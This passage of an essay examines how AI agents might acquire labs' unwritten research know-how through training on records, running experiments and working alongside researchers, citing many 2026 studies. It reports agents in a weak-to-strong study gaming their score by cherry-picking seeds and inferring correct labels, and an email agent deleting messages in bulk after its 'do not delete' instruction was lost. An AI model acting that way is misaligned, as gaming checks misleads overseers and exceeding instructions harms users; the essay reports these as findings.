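| Cost | High at the start, and again for each new base model | Low at the start, but the model reads more text on every task | Moderate, mostly for testing the lessons |
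| Freshness | Stops at the last training run | New records are available within minutes | Depends on how often the lab revises them |
| Risk if the lab releases the model | Secrets may come out in its answers | Low if outside users cannot reach the records | Low if the guide stays inside the lab |

Training may also have an advantage that the table leaves out, because a trained model could absorb patterns that can't be stated in a guide, from millions of decisions that no search would bring together. Kini and colleagues did not compare their model with one that searched the same data, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

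If a lab sells its best model after training it on the lab's research records, customers could extract some of what the model learned, and a rival could do so on a large scale through distillation. The lab can avoid this by keeping a separate version for its own staff, as Google did, but then it has to repeat the extra training with every generation. Search and written instructions keep the secrets in files, which the lab can delete or restrict access to. Files can leak too, and a guide that sums up the lab's best lessons in a few pages would be especially easy to steal.

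### How much text there is

A rough illustration shows why a lab can't simply add its records to the rest of its training data. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each write 5,000 words a day, counting code, messages and documents, for 250 days a year:

1,000 × 5,000 × 250 = 1.25 billion words a year

At four tokens for every three words, that is about 1.7 billion tokens. SmolLM3, a small model, was trained on 11 trillion. If the lab mixed its records into a corpus of that size without giving them extra weight, they would make up about one token in 6,600. Each lesson would appear once in training, among public text that might contradict it.

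The lab could give the records more weight in a later stage of training. If that stage used a trillion tokens and the lab wanted its records to make up 5% of them, it would need 50 billion tokens and would have to repeat the year's output 30 times. Hugging Face was reluctant to repeat its mathematics data more than five times. With five repetitions, the lab's records would make up only 0.8% of the mixture. The lab could get more training data from the records by turning each one into several different exercises, as Google did with its code reviews.

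Searching avoids this problem, but the search would have to find the relevant records among far more text than a model can read at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Opus 5 could read up to a million tokens at once, which is less than a thousandth of the imaginary lab's yearly output.

Google's trillion tokens amount to about 600 years of this lab's writing, partly because Google has many more engineers and decades of code, and partly because machines produce logs much faster than people type. Word counts are a poor measure of value. Wang and colleagues' 2,653 records would make a small archive, but the experiments behind them took 171,862 H100-hours, or about 65 hours each.

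### Learning to predict which idea will work

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can get better at predicting results by training on past ones. They took pairs of ideas that papers at major AI conferences had compared, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. They counted the idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, and removed all results from the descriptions of the ideas.

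This gave them 6,000 pairs for training GPT-4.1 and 1,585 for testing it. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model correct only if it was right both times. The trained model, with its search system, was right on 77% of the pairs. Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to 50% even with the same search system. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates their performance, because a model that guessed independently each time would score only about 25% under this marking rule.

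They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, five people to each pair.

| Who predicted | Accuracy on the 45 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 64.4% |

The experts spent only nine minutes on each judgement, and 45 pairs is a small sample, so the trained model's lead over the best experts could easily be luck. Still, the result does show that experience didn't help these researchers much in predicting results from a short description.

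Published papers are a biased sample, since authors usually report that their new idea did better than the alternative. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons from other researchers' unpublished projects, which had taken about 103 hours per idea and included some failures. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from below 50% to about 80%. This was still their most relevant test for a frontier lab, whose archive also consists of unpublished work.

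Later studies suggest that the skill doesn't need a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training.

Untrained models have also improved. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how much each of 269 changes would affect the score in old machine-learning competitions. Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Half the changes were meant to lower the score, which may have made the direction easier to guess. All five models underestimated the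 large effects, which a lab would most like to find.

Better predictions lead to better choices. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 choose 24 experiments over eight rounds, and the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with records from the same setup. Foster and colleagues' agent, which consulted earlier solutions from its own run, took about 15 hours to match what it had previously achieved in 24 hours.

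### What companies have done with their data

Google had been training on internal data for years before Gemini for Google. Benzinga's *Google Quietly Integrates AI Model 'Goose' To Enhance Code Writing Efficiency* reported in February 2024 that the company had trained an internal coding model on 25 years of its engineering expertise. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google has since relied more on models trained on its own code. Co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself.

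In April 2026, Meta began installing software on American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*. The software covered hundreds of websites, including GitHub and Slack, according to RTÉ. Meta wanted to teach its models ordinary computer skills such as using dropdown menus. But a recording of a researcher moving between a loss curve, a chat and a configuration file would also capture some of the steps that a finished experiment record omits.

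More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Some worried about passwords and immigration documents, and others worried that they were training their replacements. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta halted the programme on 22 June, after sensitive data turned out to be readable by anyone at the company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that it was still suspended in September, and that Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data. A lab that wants to record more of its researchers' work may find their consent harder to get than the software.

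Anthropic and OpenAI have both used internal research records to build tests for their models. The tests show that the companies keep usable records, but not whether they train models on those records.

### Objections

One objection is that records over-represent ideas that someone chose to try. If a lab's researchers share a blind spot, its archive will have it too, and a model trained on that archive may learn to reject ideas that nobody tested. The lab can correct this by using some of its resources to run experiments its researchers would normally skip. Bansal and colleagues did something similar by asking for changes that would lower the score as well as changes that would raise it. Lin and colleagues found it more useful to test the proposals that their predictor rated highest, because this exposed the ideas it was overrating.

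Records usually show what people did but not why. Mule and colleagues looked for explanations in the papers behind their training data and found usable ones for only 170 pairs. Yet their model was more accurate when it named the winner directly (77.1%) than when it learned to give reasons first (71.4%), so a model may not need the reasons for familiar kinds of experiment. Google tried to fill the gaps in its records by having a model reconstruct plausible steps behind old code changes, but one dataset in this style made the final model worse at using tools.

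Knowing why a change worked matters more when the circumstances change. One of Wang and colleagues' tests was to predict how a variant of Muon would affect a model called Nanochat. Similar changes had mostly helped other models, so the formula based on similar past cases predicted an improvement. The variant did harm instead, because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any records, presumably because it accounted for what the variant would replace.

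The most serious objection is that records go out of date. Lin and colleagues saw this happen within a single training run. A predictor with a fixed set of records picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at the start but only 37% at the end, worse than chance, because the model it was training had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated. When new results were regularly added to the records, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

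Old records keep some of their value when a lab moves to a new model. Wang and colleagues gave records from four model setups to Opus 5 and asked it about a fifth, and its average ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Records from the same setup usually raised the score more. In Lin and colleagues' tests, records from other model families hardly improved models' proposals for a new family. All these models were fairly conventional, so a completely new design would probably make more of the archive obsolete, and the lab would have to run new experiments to replace it.

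## Can they work it out by running experiments?

When a new design makes a lab's records obsolete, researchers learn how the design behaves by running experiments, and AI systems might do the same. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If researchers got most of their know-how that way, AI systems could acquire it by running the same kinds of experiments, without anyone writing it down.

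AI research suits this approach better than most laboratory work does. The builders of the TEA laser had to shape electrodes and wire up capacitors by hand. But an AI agent can change a line of code, start a run and read the score, and a lab can have many agents doing this at once. The agent doesn't need to understand a trick to benefit from it. For example, it can try ten learning rates and keep the one that works best.

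### The basic loop

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run such trials on a single chip with nobody watching. A person writes the instructions. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training code, and may not touch the code that prepares the data and measures the score. It then repeats four steps:

1. Edit the training code.
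2. Train a small language model for five minutes.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte (lower is better).
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the old code.

Suppose the agent changes the final learning rate. If the score falls from 0.980 to 0.978 (lower is better), the agent keeps the new value and starts the next trial from there. If the score rises to 0.981, it restores the old value and tries something else. Every run lasts five minutes, so a change that makes each update better but slower helps only if the improvement outweighs the loss from doing fewer updates.

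*AutoScientists* (2026) reports that a team of agents found seven improvements in 93 trials of this kind. One was a change to the final learning rate, and another seems to have been only a re-measurement of the starting score to allow for noise. The team reached a score of 0.9730. A single agent running the ordinary loop kept none of its 100 attempts, the best of which scored 0.9783. The team had separate groups working on the model's design, the training schedule and the optimiser (the method of computing updates), so it could explore several directions at once.

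### When someone else sets the goal

Anthropic's code-speed task uses a similar loop. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In under a year, models went from a threefold speedup to a 52-fold one. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of the speedup, because they all did the same task.

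A harder test used an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. People may face this problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported what happened when nine agents running on Opus 4.6 worked on it in parallel. A small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and a model with about eight times as many parameters had to learn from those judgements. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

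gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

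During development, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no set workflow. The sequence led them to run full experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea. Agents without a set workflow ran quick, small tests first, as an experienced researcher would. People did help in one way, by giving each agent a different starting direction. When they didn't, the agents drifted towards the same few methods and progressed more slowly.

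The agents' methods did not work reliably outside the original tests. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics but not on code. A third method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original tests. When Wen and colleagues then tried it on Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly, since they tried only one way of extracting the model's own preferences.

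Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted any of this. Agents that learn by trial learn whatever raises the score, so a lab has to check their discoveries on data the agents have never been able to test against.

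### Experts' ideas against many attempts

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result for the others to read. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

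For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. All had published on at least one of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic's example of the difference is deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The study therefore shows that a few hours of trial and error can produce a better method than an expert's first idea, but not that the agents had better judgement.

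Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't lack anything the experts could tell them, at least on problems with a good way to score results and a large literature. But the experts could pass on only what they could put in a written proposal, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents lack knowledge that people can't express.

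The literature mattered more. In tests on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the initial literature review and 20.7% without it. Removing the shared forum lowered the share closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. These comparisons are only suggestive because each rests on single runs.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a target loss as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, sorted the records by where each idea came from and how deep it was.

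Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold, which multiply to about 32-fold. Fairly simple changes, such as halving a cap on the model's output scores, contributed about 21-fold, and deep ideas only about 1.5-fold. This supports the case for rediscovery, since a patient agent could try many of the changes that produced much of the progress. However, a third of the later records used invented ideas, compared with one of the first 20, so imports may matter less as a field matures. The records also leave out failed attempts.

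By April 2026, the official history listed four records partly credited to AI agents. All four were fairly simple, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had spotted.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, ran two larger experiments on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, while the best human entry took 2,990. But the agents could read new human entries during the experiment and relied heavily on them. When they had to come up with original ideas, they never beat the baseline.

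They also did not always adjust the learning rate for a new optimiser before testing it, so they may have abandoned some methods that would have worked. An experienced researcher would probably avoid this mistake.

For the second experiment, in August 2026, the company removed internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record stood at 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726:

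(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 82% of the gap

Opus 5 came second with 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Fable 5 had almost nine days, three times as long as Opus 5. After the first day, Fable 5 had closed about 41% and Opus 5 about 36%, a smaller difference than is typical between two runs of the same model.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected an idea after one run, or treated a crash they had caused as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline trials with three random seeds and retested old failures when the recipe changed. Fable 5 eventually tried pairing changes that had each done harm alone, and found some pairs that helped. Jaffe and Sherburn, however, had found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed. The speedrun's rules may explain some of the difference, since an agent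 had to average eight runs to claim a record.

Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of how much scores varied by chance, but the estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the variation themselves. In 42 runs, they also discovered that repeating an experiment with the same seed gives slightly different results because of how the chips do arithmetic. Prime Intellect had deliberately withheld this. Agents that knew it could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

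### Discovering or remembering

The speedrun doesn't show whether the agents discovered these tricks or remembered them. A model without internet access may still have read about a trick during training, and Prime Intellect found that the winning methods all resembled published ones. The agents still had to work out which methods suited this recipe and how to combine them, which is a large part of what practitioners know. But the experiment is weaker evidence that agents can work out know-how that has never been made public.

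Other results are much weaker. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with about 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

Rediscovery also has to be affordable. METR (2026) estimates that people working on the speedrun spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1% improvement. It proposes comparing agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value. METR's own trials allowed each agent up to $10,000, which would pay for an improvement of about 4% by people, so an agent that spent it all and achieved less would be worse value than a person. The comparison is slightly unfair to agents, because their budget has to cover chips as well, while the human figure covers only labour.

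### Does the experience add up?

A researcher who finishes one project starts the next with lessons from it. Most experiments with agents start each problem from scratch, so they can't show whether agents do the same. To test this, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started afresh every time. The sequences came from nine families, including forecasting electricity use and finding the equation behind a set of measurements.

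They measured the final result and search efficiency, which is the average over the 30 minutes of the best score the agent had found so far. An agent scores zero until it produces something that works. If it reaches 80 points after 6 minutes and never improves, its search efficiency is 80 × 24/30, or 64. If it takes 12 minutes to get there, its search efficiency is 48.

| Agent | Gain in search efficiency from keeping experience | Gain in final result |
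| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. The agents with experience were ahead by 24 points on average a quarter of the way through a task, but by 1.2 points at the end.

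Most of the gain came from a faster start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it had experience. At its usual final score of about 73, starting that much sooner adds about 22 points of search efficiency, roughly its whole gain. Once Qin and colleagues accounted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent improved faster because of its experience. The agents seem to have carried over working code and routines more than an understanding of what to try next.

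A further test replaced the full history with short cards on which agents had written lessons from earlier tasks. Some agents got cards from related tasks, some from unrelated tasks, and some got none. Cards from related tasks improved the first solution for three of the four agents tested but made those three search less efficiently. With these cards, the fourth agent, Sonnet 4.6, produced a worse first solution but searched more efficiently. Sometimes an agent relied too much on an old lesson and stayed with a weaker type of model.

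These tasks were short, and none involved training a language model. Qin and colleagues also ran most of the comparisons only once. On the artificial tasks, the benefit tended to grow later in the sequence, so months of experience might help more than two hours did. The models' parameters never changed, but a lab could also train a model on its past trials, which would be closer to how people gain experience.

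### A memory of what failed

Agents could fill one of the largest gaps in the public record, the lack of failed attempts, because they can log every failure with almost no extra work. Getting later agents to use the log well is harder. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) had a separate agent turn each failure into a short record. The record contains what the first agent tried, what happened and a recommended alternative. It also classifies the failure by cause (the method or only the code) and by scope (local, limited to certain conditions or general). Before its next experiment, a research agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason.

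This format would have suited Hugging Face's trials of Muon, which a bug may have spoiled. If the failure had been recorded as inconclusive and possibly due to the code, later readers would have known that Muon was worth trying again.

Wang first tested the records on scientific coding problems, using Sonnet 4.6.

| What the agent had when it tried again | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 31.6% |
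| A record of one failed attempt | 36.8% |
| The raw code and output from three rounds | 44.7% |
| One record summarising three failed rounds | 47.4% |

The percentages would fit a set of 38 problems, which would make the difference between the last two rows a single problem. The summary was also 28% shorter than the raw output, so its clearer benefit was keeping the useful information in less space.

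The second test was closer to research. Agents explored a recently proposed set of equations for waves interacting with a current, and recorded 43 failures and 15 successes. Other agents then attempted three new problems about the same equations. They solved none without records, one with only the successes, and all three with only the failures. On four problems about a different set of equations, agents solved none without the same records and two with them.

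Wang suggests that failures helped more because a method that works on one problem often breaks on a related one, and a record of the failure shows where. The result is only suggestive because it comes from three problems, but it fits the earlier finding that research agents without such records keep returning to the same few ideas.

### Tricks that depend on scale

The main objection to learning by experiment is that agents can run many trials only if the trials are small, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. A trick may help only small models or only large ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, methods that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones.

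A lab will discover that a trick works only on small models when it tests the trick on a larger one, but if the agent discards a trick early because it works only on large models, the lab may never learn what it missed. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the innovations with the largest efficiency gains were those whose benefits grow with scale, so the lab could miss some of the largest gains this way.

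Some discoveries made on small models also work on larger ones. Muon began as a speedrun entry for a model with 124 million parameters, and the developers of the far larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but frontier models are at least a thousand times larger than speedrun models.

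### What a realistic trial costs

If a frontier training run takes 10²⁶ operations and a trial needs 1% of that to give a trustworthy answer, each trial takes 10²⁴ operations, and a hundred trials use as much compute as the run itself. A reasonable rate for an H100 chip is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so each trial would take about 700,000 chip-hours. The runs in Prime Intellect's first experiment averaged 1.4 chip-hours, so one realistic trial would take as many chip-hours as about half a million of them.

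Even a trial of this size uses a much smaller model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If a lab shrinks both by the same factor, a trial with 1% of the compute trains a model a tenth of the size on a tenth as much text.

| Operations per trial | Share of the final run | Size of the model compared with the final one | Trials for the price of the final run |
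| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 1% | 1/10 | 100 |
| 10²² | 0.01% | 1/100 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.0001% | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A lab could combine the rows by testing 1,000 ideas at 10²² operations each, then the best ten at 10²⁴ each. Each stage would use a tenth as much compute as the final run, so together they would use a fifth. Hugging Face used a larger share than that on trials and debugging for SmolLM3, so this is feasible. But the first stage would still eliminate ideas that work only on large models.

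Experiments cost the same for human researchers, but they have already seen the results of past large runs. Giving an agent the lab's records would be far cheaper than paying for those runs again so that it could rediscover the results.

### Getting more out of small trials

Labs can reduce the problem with scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as compute grows. The lab tests an idea at several small sizes and looks at the trend. Suppose a new method starts with 3% more avoidable loss than the old one (the part of the loss that better training could remove). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts that loss by 12% for the new method and 10% for the old one. After n such increases, the ratio between them is:

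new ÷ old = 1.03 × (0.88 ÷ 0.90)ⁿ

The new method is still slightly worse after one increase in size, with a ratio of 1.007. It is better after two (0.985) and about 6% better after four (0.941). An agent that tested only the smallest size would reject the method, but testing the three smallest sizes would show that it becomes better as size increases.

Scaling laws can predict some results of training runs much larger than the ones they were fitted to. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But it also found some of the model's abilities hard to predict, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Researchers also can't tell from a trend whether a trick that fails in their largest trial would work at a larger scale.

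Labs can also set up their models so that good settings carry over from small to large. One method, μP, adjusts the initial weights and the learning rate as layers get wider, so that an update changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any size. With optimisers like AdamW, a hidden layer ten times as wide gets a tenth of the learning rate. The lab can then search for the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This removes much of the need to tune large models, but the lab can't use it to find out whether a new design or dataset will help.

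The third remedy is to choose trials better. On small tasks, Opus 5.5 already needs less than half as much chip time as the best experts. If that held for large trials, a lab could learn as much from 100 of them as it now does from about 200, though each trial would cost as much as before.

Agents sometimes replace a training run with a simulation that takes almost no compute, but this can mislead them too. In the speedrun, Kimi K3 used a simulation to improve a formula inside Muon until the formula was almost perfect by the mathematical standard the model had chosen. When the model tried the new formula in training, the loss was slightly higher than before.

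### Where scale matters less, and where it matters most

The objection is weaker for post-training, because agents can often experiment on the final model itself. Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 agents try to fix misbehaviour in a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agents tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the agents were working to raise this particular score, while Anthropic's training has to serve many other purposes.

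Agents can also handle post-training from start to finish. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system that did this with public data for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once the system had removed the practical obstacles, the clearest remaining limit was that the agents' ideas were too alike. More compute may not fix this, because Wen and colleagues' agents also converged on a few methods until people gave them different starting points.

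Small trials help least with faults that appear only in very large or very long runs, such as SmolLM3's data-loading slowdown or the hardware failures of a huge cluster. A lab could deliberately break machines in a smaller cluster so that agents can practise, but only with faults that somebody has already thought of. Agents would have to learn about the others during the full run, when mistakes are most expensive.

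## Can they pick it up by working with human researchers?

A human newcomer seldom has to deal with a failing training run alone, because a colleague has usually seen one before. Researchers at frontier labs now work with agents all day, so agents could in principle learn from experienced colleagues too. But agents have difficulty keeping what they learn after a session ends.

### What an apprentice gets

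New researchers learn partly by watching senior colleagues choose which of ten ideas to try first, which graphs to open, and how long to let a doubtful run continue. Those colleagues also correct them, often within minutes. Because they all share an office and a chat channel, new researchers also overhear arguments and find out whose results other people trust.

Anthropic says its staff usually take on more responsibility as they learn. A beginner does assigned tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, the same person gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

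Agents have a rough counterpart for each part of this.

| What the apprentice does | Counterpart for an agent | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watches a colleague's choices | Logs of researchers' sessions with agents | Choices made away from the keyboard |
| Takes corrections | Messages that redirect the agent, and edits to its work | The reason for the correction |
| Sees what gets approved | Accepted and rejected code and proposals | How much each fault counted |
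| Asks questions | Interviews with experts | Whatever the experts cannot put into words |
| Shares a setting | Access to chat and meetings | Trust and reputation that nobody mentions |

Session logs may be the most valuable of these. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The logs therefore contain many examples of the planning that agents do least. They also contain people's mistakes, including the detours that Anthropic used in its next-step study, so a model that simply imitated researchers would copy their mistakes too.

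Interviews are probably the least useful, since the expert tutors explained their own skill less well than a model did.

### How a correction could last

Suppose the loss jumps during a training run and the agent watching it proposes going back to an earlier checkpoint. A researcher tells it to wait, because the jump comes from a batch of unusual text and the run will recover. The agent can use this advice for the rest of the session. But the session doesn't change the model's parameters, so the lab needs a way to keep the lesson for later sessions.

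The easiest method is a written note. The researcher or the agent adds a line such as "a jump in the loss after new data begins is usually harmless" to a file that every agent reads before starting work. But the researcher may have judged the jump harmless after also glancing at the size of the gradients or remembering the same dataset from a year ago. The note leaves that out, so an agent that relied on it could ignore a real divergence.

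Notes lose more information when agent software shortens them to save space. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. The instruction not to delete disappeared when the software summarised the conversation, and the agent started deleting her emails in bulk.

In software engineering, Spangher and colleagues found a gap of 8% to 28% between written criteria and a model trained directly on people's judgements. They also found that a model lost more of the unwritten preference as they gave the written criteria more weight. If agents' notes have the same effect, a long rulebook could make an agent worse at judgements it had already learned.

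The lab could instead store the whole episode: the graph, the agent's proposal, the researcher's reply and what happened to the run. When another agent sees a jump in the loss, it searches for similar cases and reads this one. A stored case keeps details that nobody knew were important. However, the agent has to find it and notice if the dataset has changed since. A single case also can't show when the advice fails, because the agent would need to see some runs that did not recover.

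Training takes the most work:

1. The lab collects thousands of moments when researchers corrected agents, and cuts each session off just before the correction.
2. It pairs what the agent proposed with what the researcher wanted, and adds the outcome where there is one.
3. It trains the model to prefer the better choice, mixing in older data as Google did.
4. It tests the new model on sessions it left out of the training, then gives it to the staff.

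With enough examples, a model trained like this could learn a cue that no researcher has ever named, such as the shape of the jumps that experienced people ignore. A single correction would have almost no effect. The model also can't learn the lesson until the next round of training, and the lab can't easily remove it if it turns out to be wrong. The model might learn something cruder than the lab intended, for example that researchers like agents to leave runs alone.

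All three methods pass on the teacher's errors. The laser experts who insisted on precisely shaped electrodes would have given an agent the same bad advice, so the lab should record outcomes as well as corrections.

### Agents on the staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of agents working among researchers. By mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time humans worked. The figure shows how much contact agents have with researchers, but it doesn't measure results, and it would rise if people just left more agents running.

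OpenAI's help channel is better evidence about know-how. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Many of those questions were probably about OpenAI's own systems, which no public text explains. Agents can evidently supply a lot of this relational know-how, but they may work out each answer afresh from the code, logs and old support threads instead of remembering it, as a colleague who had learned the systems would.

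People still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. Some interventions must have passed on know-how, while others may only have granted permission or changed the goal. If agents were learning from their colleagues, we would expect people to repeat the same correction less often over time, even with the same underlying model. OpenAI does not report whether this happens.

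Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only when the agent had clearly finished the task without needing correction. Anthropic released several new models during those months, so much of the rise probably comes from better general skill. The figures don't show whether any one model improved with time on the job.

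Anthropic's example of an open-ended task is finding out why a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

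This troubleshooting was impressive, and it took very little inside knowledge. Claude had access to the running jobs, so it could rule out causes one by one, much as Hugging Face had done with the seed bug. An experienced engineer might have suspected the flag immediately, but the next copy of Claude will suspect it only if someone has saved the lesson.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher used a short prompt to tell Sol to find the right training configurations, choose chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it for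 Luna and run the job, which would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

So Sol didn't have to acquire the judgement behind the recipe, because its developers had already put the results in a file. This still matters for automation, because a team doesn't have to explain its recipe again if an agent can carry it over to a new model. But someone had to work out the recipe first, and at the time OpenAI rated all the GPT-5.6 models below High for AI self-improvement.

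Sol also worked on making itself run faster. OpenAI says that it designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that proposes words for the main model to check, and that it monitored the helper's training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. People had to do this monitoring and repair by hand for OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022. Sol may have learned how to do it from public logbooks, OpenAI's records or practice during its own training, but OpenAI doesn't say.

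Both companies are describing their own products with data that outsiders can't check. OpenAI did include some unflattering figures, such as how often people had to intervene.

### The continual-learning objection

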